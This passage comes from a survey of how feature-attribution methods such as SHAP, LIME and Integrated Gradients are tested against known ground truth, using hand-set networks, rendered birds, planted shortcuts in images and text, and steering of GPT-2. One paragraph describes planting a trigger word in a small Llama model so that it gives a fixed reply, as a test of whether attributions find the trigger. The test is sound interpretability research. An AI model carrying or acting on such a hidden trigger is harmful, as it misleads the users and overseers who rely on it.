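2. With $x$ still at 0, set $c$ to 0. The output stays at 0, so age gets 0.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders. Age contributes nothing if it is added before salary and 4 if it is added after, so age gets 2 and salary gets 4. Exact Shapley values would fail this test, with a mean squared error of 4. But they would be more useful than the key to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age, because changing the age category alone would lower this applicant's score from 6 to 2.

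In another test, a category cancels a feature's effect. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but has no effect if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Lee and colleagues reset the category first, so the feature's expected score is its full original effect and the category's is the same amount with the opposite sign. Gradient-based methods gave both a score of zero and did badly. If Lee and colleagues had used the same order as in the interaction test, both expected scores would have been zero and the gradient methods would have been exactly right.

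The table shows mean squared errors on the hand-set networks, where 0 is perfect. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through a network's layers. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of features. In the "informative zero" test, a value of zero changes the output, as a heart rate of zero would. In the AND test, the output is true only if all ten inputs are true.

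| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | Informative zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
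| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Every method passes the weighted-sum test, but none passes every test. The AND test is the most informative about SHAP. Its answer key divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to reverse the output, and exact Shapley values do the same by symmetry. Shapley sampling has an error of only 0.010. Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity with an error of 0.355, so the error here comes from the approximation, not the Shapley value.

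Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. On these, Integrated Gradients did better on cancellation (0.060) and worse on interaction (0.084) than on the hand-set networks. A category takes only the values 0 and 1, so the data don't determine what a network outputs in between. Integrated Gradients depends on those in-between outputs. The hand-set networks probably switch abruptly between the two values and the trained ones gradually. A result on a hand-set network may therefore not hold for a trained network that gives the same answers on all the data.

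Hand-set networks are very good at exposing faulty software. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class score, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so those features should receive zero attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong case, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

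When they moved to language models, they could no longer guarantee that the answer key was correct. They trained a small Llama model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and scored methods by how much of their attribution fell on that word. On a version with aggressive training, deleting one token at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, Kernel SHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. On a version with gentler training, no method exceeded 0.078, although that model also responded to the trigger every time. Either all the methods failed on the gentler model or other words in the prompt also affected its reply, and the key can't be used to tell which because nobody set that model's weights by hand.

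### Removing a bird's beak

Networks in practical use are trained, not set by hand like the colour counter. To get ground truth for a trained network, researchers have to intervene on its inputs, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by running their colour counter with and without its unpredictable response to unknown colours. They ranked eight attribution methods using a common test that adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and tracks the output, then compared this ranking with the one based on the known ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.42 without the unpredictable response and 0.02 with it. The rankings in the paper's appendix give different correlations, 0.76 and −0.36, but the correlation is still lower with the unpredictable response.

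Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid the problem by making the altered inputs familiar to the network. They rendered 50,000 training images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because a program draws the birds, it can leave out the beak and draw whatever was behind it, with no hole or grey patch. Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. When the remaining parts fitted several species, they trained the network to treat all those species as equally likely.

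The answer key for a test image is the drop in the network's score for the species when each part is removed. Hesse and colleagues add up a method's attribution within each part and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the drops. They report the result on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts their results back to ordinary correlations and covers two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Grad-CAM produces coarse heat maps from a late layer of a network, and RISE hides random areas of the image and averages the results.

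| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no map, which can't rank the parts, so LIME's score of 0 in the original results isn't a measurement.

The same methods were much better at selecting the parts that matter. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, VGG16 still named the same species for 92% of the images. LIME did about as well. Readers can therefore expect these methods to be better at listing the relevant parts than at identifying which part mattered most.

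Some of the weakness in ranking may come from the key. It is made by removing one part at a time, which gives a full account of a network only if the network handles each part separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. It is doubtful in their data because the parts carry overlapping information about the species. The designs allow 2,592 combinations, but only 50 are species. Without the tail, which has the most variants, the other four parts still allow 288 combinations, usually enough to identify the bird. A network that can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail may lose little when one of them is removed, and the key will then rate both as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues recognise that an attribution map may be too simple a summary of such a network.

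### Nine methods on three kinds of data

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this approach beyond colour images. Their key always comes from the trained model, so it remains valid when the model is inaccurate. They use three kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They reduce the FunnyBirds images to black and white and drop three species that then look the same as others. The key is the change in output when a part disappears.
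- **Time series.** They trace the outline of each silhouette and record its distance from a central point, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 values. To intervene, they remove a part from the picture and trace the outline again.
- **Tabular data.** Three features each take one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The label is positive when $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. The key for a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature moves down by one step, or 0.01.

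Their main measure compares a method's scores $e$ with the key $g$:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(e,g) = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

SIM measures how much the two lists overlap when both contain no negative values and are scaled to add up to 1. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The table gives the averages for all nine methods. LORE fits simple decision rules around an input, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series that scores intervals instead of single time points.

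| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (sign dropped) | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |

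Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no current method consistently reaches high fidelity. The tabular column seems to support the stronger conclusion that the plain gradient is nearly perfect and SHAP is poor.

### Why the gradient scored 0.98

The tabular key is the change in output over a step of 0.01, which is almost the same as the gradient once scaling removes a constant factor. A score of 0.98 therefore confirms that the software calculates gradients correctly, but it is little evidence of whether gradients make good explanations. OpenXAI's comparison with a model's coefficients favoured gradients in the same way.

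Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP all measure how much each feature contributes relative to a baseline of zero, which is not what the answer key measures. Their scores range only from 0.60 to 0.64, as one would expect if the three methods produced similar attributions.

The two quantities can be far apart even for a single input. Suppose the network has learned the sum of sines and the input is $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2)$. Then $x_1$ contributes a lot to the sum, but a further small change in it has little effect because the sine curve flattens as its feature approaches 1.

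| Scores, scaled to add up to 1 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key: effect of one small step | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | – |
| Exact contribution since zero | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Equal scores for all features | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The exact contributions, which are also the Shapley values of the sum, score only 0.51. A method that ignored the model and assigned one third to every feature would score 0.86. Over the whole range of inputs, this method would average roughly 0.73 if the network follows the rule. That is higher than the averages for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME, and not far below LORE's 0.784. Without this baseline, a reader could easily take 0.64 for moderately good performance.

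Shapley values score below 1 in the same way on the three-feature model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. Scaled to add up to 1, the exact Shapley values are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and the removal scores are $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$. Their overlap is $0.2 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13$, or about 0.87, so even exact Shapley values score only 0.87 against an answer key made by removing single features. The removal scores would also get 0.87 if the answer key consisted of Shapley values.

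The silhouettes test this explanation, because their key comes from removing a whole part instead of taking a small step. The gradient no longer leads there, scoring 0.378 against 0.380 for Integrated Gradients.

Ground truth taken from the model establishes how the model responds to one kind of change. It removes the doubt about whether the model learned the intended rule, but the evaluator still has to choose the change, and that choice favours methods that measure the effect of the same change. A method can score low because it calculated its intended quantity inaccurately, or because it accurately calculated a quantity other than the one the ground truth measures. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to compare the method's output with an exact calculation of the quantity it is meant to estimate, as the AND test does for Kernel SHAP.

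### Settings that lower a score

Some of the low scores have more ordinary causes. On silhouettes and tabular data, Kernel SHAP had 25 samples, while LIME had 1,500. The difference hardly matters for three features, which have only eight on/off patterns, but 25 runs of the model can't separate the effects of dozens of image segments.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP scored only 0.007 on time series because it treats each moment as an independent feature, and that the small set of background examples may also have hurt it. If the ground truth spread importance evenly over 1,251 moments, a method that put all its credit on about nine of them would score 0.007. The regression inside Kernel SHAP may therefore have set nearly all the scores to zero. T-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for stretches of time, reached 0.424, so Shapley values themselves do not explain the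 low score.

The silhouette scores also vary widely between images. For Integrated Gradients, the mean is 0.380 and the standard deviation is 0.430. Since the score must lie between 0 and 1, a spread this large is possible only if many images score close to 0 and many others close to 1. A second measure, which tests whether a method gives relevant pixels higher scores than random ones, reverses the order of the methods. LIME, the worst method by SIM, gets 0.932, while the gradient gets 0.500, the level of chance. LIME divides the image into segments that separate the bird from the background, so it finds the bird easily but distributes credit badly among the bird's parts.

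### Steering a language model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity while it processes real data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that attribution methods work on internal representations as well as on inputs. It recommends them for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but says they are not enough on their own to explain the model's internal computation.

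In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using sentences from film reviews. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converted the activity in one of GPT-2's layers into 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at a time. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict from these features whether a review was positive, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output.

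They then steered GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time and recorded how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that the classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of the sentences.

The size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect. For direction, meaning whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the classifier was a small neural network, the correlations were 0.279 and −0.157. For that network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method agreed with each other far better, correlating at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

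The result is weaker evidence that SHAP is unfaithful, because SHAP explained the classifier while steering tested GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup to find out whether the scores reveal what matters in the language model. But their SHAP values are exact for a linear classifier, so the gap must come from differences between the classifier and GPT-2, or between a SHAP score and the effect of steering, rather than from an error in SHAP's account of the classifier.

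The way they averaged the scores explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation over the test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance, and its sign is close to a coin flip. Steering always raises the feature, so its direction should depend on $w_j$ alone. The weights did in fact predict direction, with a correlation of 0.410. SHAP scores for single sentences, which don't suffer from this averaging, also did better than the averages, though the correlation was only 0.144 among active features.

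In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to create changes in sentiment with a known cause. They either added a short clause containing a sentiment word to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then measured how well SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the formula for a linear classifier gives an inactive feature the same score whether somebody deleted the word or it was never there.

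## Do attributions reveal a shortcut that a model is known to use?

The correct attributions are known for a hand-set network that counts colours, but such a network has little in common with one that reads X-rays. As a compromise, researchers plant a shortcut in real data and train an ordinary network that can't do well without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on its X-rays. Cancer is much more common there than at a general hospital, so a model trained on images from both places may learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer. Developers hope an attribution map will reveal this.

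How hard it is to find a shortcut with an attribution map depends on what the developer already knows. If an evaluator knows that the model uses a timestamp in the images, they only need to check whether the map highlights it, which is a test of sensitivity. A developer who only suspects the timestamp also needs the map not to highlight it when the model ignores it, so specificity matters too. A developer who has never thought about timestamps has to notice the timestamp among everything else on the map, perhaps while looking at images that don't contain one.

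Zhou and colleagues point out that a suspected artefact can be tested more simply without attributions, by adding it to some images, removing it from others, and comparing the model's outputs. Attributions are therefore most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but most experiments have tested them on shortcuts the evaluator already knew about.

### Making the planted feature indispensable

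A network may ignore a planted feature even if it predicts the label perfectly. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark in which the background always revealed whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on it was highly accurate with the background alone, but also with the animal alone, so an answer key that marked only the background was unjustified. They prevent this in two steps:

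1. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin flips.
2. They alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image and to no negative one.

A network that exceeds the limit must be using the alteration. A network that guessed would have less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy with 200 test images and $r = 0.5$.

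The images were photographs of similar bird species. Besides watermarks, the alterations were blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe with random pixels. The answer key contains every pixel that the alteration could have changed, even in images that Zhou and colleagues left alone, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence. They score a map by the share of its attribution inside this region $F$:

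$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. An ideal score is close to 100%. A map of random values would score the percentage of the image that the region covers, so 50% is a good score for a small watermark but no better than random for a stripe that covers half the image.

### What the maps highlighted

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$ and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region therefore received roughly three times as much attribution as one outside. This is well above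 chance, but almost a third of the total attribution was still in the wrong place.

Some of that third may be correct, because the other pixels could shift the network's output slightly even though its high accuracy shows that they rarely change its decision. Other results are stronger evidence against the methods. The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction. A network had to rely more on the planted feature as its accuracy rose during training, but attribution to that feature rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also gave more attribution to larger watermarks, although developers most need help finding the ones that are easy to overlook.

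Zhou and colleagues then restored some of the original link between images and labels by raising $r$. Using the Shapley formula to divide up a near-perfect network's accuracy gives the planted region a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. This minimum falls as $r$ rises, and SHAP's attributions fell in the same way for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This is a loose test of SHAP, because SHAP divides up the network's output, not its accuracy.

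To plant a shortcut in text, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network had to use the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. It combined the words of a review using attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

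In a harder version, the articles in the second half of each review depended on the label and those in the first half were random. Over eleven training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention and the random ones 12.6%. One likely reason is that earlier layers mix information from neighbouring words, so the network can get information about an article by attending to the word next to it.

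Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing the real model. In it, developers train models that are certain to use known features and check that their chosen method highlights those features. Zhou and colleagues also want researchers to test new attribution methods against such ground truth before anyone deploys them.

### Rules that combine several objects

While the networks in these experiments needed only one planted feature, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) studies networks that combine several. Its benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The labels follow one of seven rules. Two rules are simple, such as "1 if the large box is present", and five are complex, such as "if the small box is present, go by the large box; otherwise,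 go by the letter". Kim and colleagues confirmed that each network followed its rule by testing the network on new images with every combination of objects that the rule covers.

Their main score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the key share divided by the area that either covers. They count a map as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. Since they keep only as many of the map's top pixels as the key contains, more than two-thirds of those pixels must lie on the right objects. They call the cutoff lenient for such simple images and adopted it because it is common in evaluations on real images. It is still stricter than the F1 score of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues required for their colour counter, which equals an IoU of only 0.33 for yes-or-no maps. A second measure, the share of attribution on the relevant objects, also has a cutoff of 0.5.

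With simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and two other early methods failed. By the share measure, only one version of DeepLIFT passed on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects for both simple rules.

With complex rules, no method reached an average IoU of 0.5. By the share measure, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers, only just reached the cutoff on average. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP scored lower. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not work out the rule from its maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the cutoff, even for simple rules.

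The answer key probably accounts for part of the drop. Suppose an image contains both boxes and a B, and the network follows the complex rule above. The letter counts as irrelevant in the answer key because the small box is present. But Shapley values also average over orders in which the letter is added before the small box, where the letter does matter. If the network outputs 0.5 when it has neither the small box nor a letter, exact Shapley values give the letter a quarter of the total attribution. The other three-quarters would still be above the 0.5 cutoff, so the answer key can explain why an image like this would score lower, but not why it would fail.

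### Highlighting a shortcut that the model ignores

An attribution method that always highlights hospital tags would pass any test that uses only models with a hospital-tag shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore also tested networks without the shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut in hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

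The researchers measured how much a network relied on a shortcut by adding the tag to images that the network did not assign to the tag's class, then counting how many switched to that class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted shortcut.

The table shows how visually similar the maps for tagged images were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

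| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient map looked more like evidence of a shortcut when the network didn't use one. Guided Backprop would have scored highest in a test limited to networks that use the tag, but it also came closest to a false alarm on normal networks in all three tasks. Average similarities can't be converted into sensitivity and specificity, and the measure may also give maps higher scores for being blank in the same places. Even so, scores of 0.76 and 0.73 give a reader little basis for telling the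 two kinds of network apart. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods were poor at revealing it, even to an evaluator who knew about it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar problem in a larger experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with a watermark on half of each, and a third without watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut. Its networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on data like their training data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

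All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Pixels in the watermark's area typically received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Treating double the average as a sign of a shortcut would give high sensitivity but a specificity near zero.

A better threshold would help only slightly. The difference in training data between the first two groups explained at most 3% of the variance in the watermark's relative attribution. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 3% means the groups' averages are 0.35 standard deviations apart. The sensitivity and specificity of the best threshold would then sum to about 1.14, compared with 1 for guessing. The separation on watermarked images would be larger if the 3% also covers images without watermarks, but Clark and colleagues describe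 the two distributions for watermarked images as hard to tell apart by eye.

They conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. They also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values. For networks trained on data that included watermarks, Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP they tested then gave the watermark less attribution than the same area had without it. The networks were about as accurate as before. A baseline of zero would produce this result, because zero means black in the usual coding and white in the reversed one, and these methods assign little attribution to pixels close to the baseline.

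The attributions in the second group could be correct, since the harmless watermark may act as a suppressor, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. But even if the watermark does affect the output, a developer can't tell from that whether the network has learned a shortcut.

### Telling two vision-language models apart

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, trained two networks with the same design to answer questions about grids of shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. The first network's training images also had red squares on the wrong side, so it had to learn spatial relations. In the second network's training images, every red square was on the correct side, so it could just count red squares. The second network's accuracy fell from 100% to 49% on the first network's images.

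The MultiViz method put about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both networks. MultiSHAP, which uses Shapley interactions between words and image patches, put 62% there for the network that used positions and 69% for the one that didn't. Belsare and colleagues infer that MultiSHAP favours the shortcut. But the difference may come from the images, since those made for the shortcut network contain no red squares on the wrong side for a map to highlight. Their answer key also treats such squares as irrelevant, although a network has to process them to exclude them. The MultiViz result is more worrying, because a developer couldn't tell from its scores that the networks work differently.

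### Actor names in film reviews

Attributions did better in a test on a language model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and linked one actor's name to negative reviews and another's to positive ones. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained the planted names, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

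The detection test inserted either this actor's name or a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews and compared the attributions that the names received. The random names controlled for false alarms. LIME separated the actor's name from the random names better than Integrated Gradients, and about as well as a new method that traces the influence of individual attention heads back to words. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needed only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

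Eshuijs and colleagues designed the new method after studying how GPT-2 processed this shortcut, and they caution that it may not work for other shortcuts. They cite Bastings and colleagues (2022), who found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on its settings. In their test, Eshuijs and colleagues also tell the detector which words to compare, so the test covers only suspected shortcuts.

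### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tried to simulate a developer who does not suspect a shortcut. They first compared maps from shortcut and normal networks on images without the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is fairly weak by their own scale, so the maps differed. But a developer rarely has a normal network to compare with and would not know what the difference meant.

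Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. The maps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median rating from people who saw SmoothGrad maps was still 3. The median was 2 only among people who had both a warning and a tool that tests for named concepts.

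Sometimes a shortcut causes an error in an image that doesn't contain the shortcut feature. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such an error can't highlight the missing patch, so the developer has to search the training data.

Several newer methods look for patterns across many images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) rank image regions by their attributions over a whole data set. They compare the ranking for the model under test with those for a model trained on balanced data and a model that predicts a sensitive attribute. The user has to choose that attribute in advance, and so must already have some suspicion about the shortcut. Another difficulty, raised in *Discovery and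 Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), is that combining attributions across a data set assumes that the shortcut affects the same area in every image.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much attribution goes to a fixed list of legitimate concepts. As networks relied more on a planted shortcut, this attribution fell along with their accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. A developer could take a drop as a warning that something has replaced the expected concepts, but would not learn what it is. *SPELUNKA* (2026) doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts because it uses image captions and language models to propose associations that a vision-language model may have learned.

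*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best detection rates. They built classifiers for paired images and text on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model that also accepts images. They planted a marker in 2% of a set of digit images, a telltale line in 2% of the accompanying texts, and a hospital marker in 6% of a set of X-ray studies. Their method generates edits that change a prediction, then uses them to divide the credit between the image, the text and their interaction. It flags a prediction if this division is unusual compared with a reference set, so the user doesn't need to know what the shortcut looks like. The table shows the results for three thresholds, where a higher threshold flags more cases.

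| | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, marker in digit image | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity, line in digit text | 62% | 74% | 81% |
| Specificity, digits | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Sensitivity, marker on X-ray | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity, X-rays | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Even the worst combination, the line of text at the 5% threshold, has a sum of 1.62. However, the samples were tiny, with at most 15 digit cases or 10 X-ray cases per group. If 10 clean X-ray cases produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (95% confidence limit).

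Hasić and colleagues applied the same procedure to standard attributions. With Kernel SHAP, the chance that a shortcut case looked more unusual than a clean one was 77% on digits and 66% on X-rays; guessing would give 50%. Kernel SHAP also located the markers poorly, with an IoU of 0.33 on digits and 0.14 on X-rays, compared with 0.97 and 0.84 for the new method. InterSHAP, which uses Shapley values to separate the contributions of image, text and their interaction, detected shortcut cases almost exactly as well as the new method, but it can't show where in the image the shortcut is.

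The approach depends on the shortcut being rare. The reference sets contained 100 or 200 cases, with only four examples of each shortcut, so reliance on a marker stood out. Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may go undetected. In Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs, where the watermark determined every label, reliance on it would have looked normal.

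## Why do SHAP variants disagree, and where does each go wrong?

In several of the benchmarks so far, one version of SHAP did well where another did badly. They may have estimated different quantities, because SHAP variants differ in their value function $v(S)$, the rule for what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. Or they may have estimated the same quantity with different amounts of error. All the variants use the same Shapley formula to turn $v(S)$ into scores.

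### Four ways to leave a feature out

Most models can't run with features missing, so a value function usually has to replace the absent features with something. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $\bar S$ the set of absent features and $X$ a random row of data.

- **Single baseline:** $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. The absent features take their values from one reference input $x'$.
- **Interventional:** $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The absent features take their values from random rows of data, whatever the known values are, and the outputs are averaged.
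- **Conditional:** $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The average covers only rows that match the known values.
- **Path-dependent:** this rule applies only to decision trees, which send an input through a series of splits, each testing one feature, until it reaches a leaf that holds an output.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the input's own branch when it knows the feature at a split. When that feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the shares of training rows that went each way. If the top split of tree $T$ tests feature $i$, then

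$$v_T(S) = \begin{cases} v_{T_x}(S) & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_L\,v_{T_L}(S) + p_R\,v_{T_R}(S) & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Here $T_L$ and $T_R$ are the two branches, $p_L$ and $p_R$ are their shares of the training rows, and $T_x$ is the branch that $x$ takes. At a leaf, $v$ is the leaf's output.

| Tool | Value function | Sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Interventional | A limited sample of feature sets; a limited sample of background rows |
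| TreeSHAP with background data | Interventional | A limited sample of background rows |
| TreeSHAP without background data | Path-dependent | None from sampling |
| DeepSHAP | Interventional | A limited sample of background rows; shortcuts in the calculation |

The names of SHAP methods have caused some confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but Kernel SHAP estimates those averages by assuming features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes Kernel SHAP as interventional. TreeSHAP can return either of two quantities, depending on how the user calls it. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the standard software computes path-dependent values if the user supplies no background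 data.

DeepSHAP is fast because it passes credit back through a network's layers instead of trying out sets of features. It does not always give exact Shapley values for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for both these networks and linear models. For example, the output of the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ is 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 1 at the input $(1,1)$. It stays at 0 when only one feature is present, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. DeepSHAP divides the credit in proportion to each feature's weight times its change from the baseline, which gives 0.67 and 0.33.

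### A model that ignores one of its inputs

The difference between interventional and conditional SHAP is easiest to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated features. Let $f = x_1$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. In the input we want to explain, both features equal 1.

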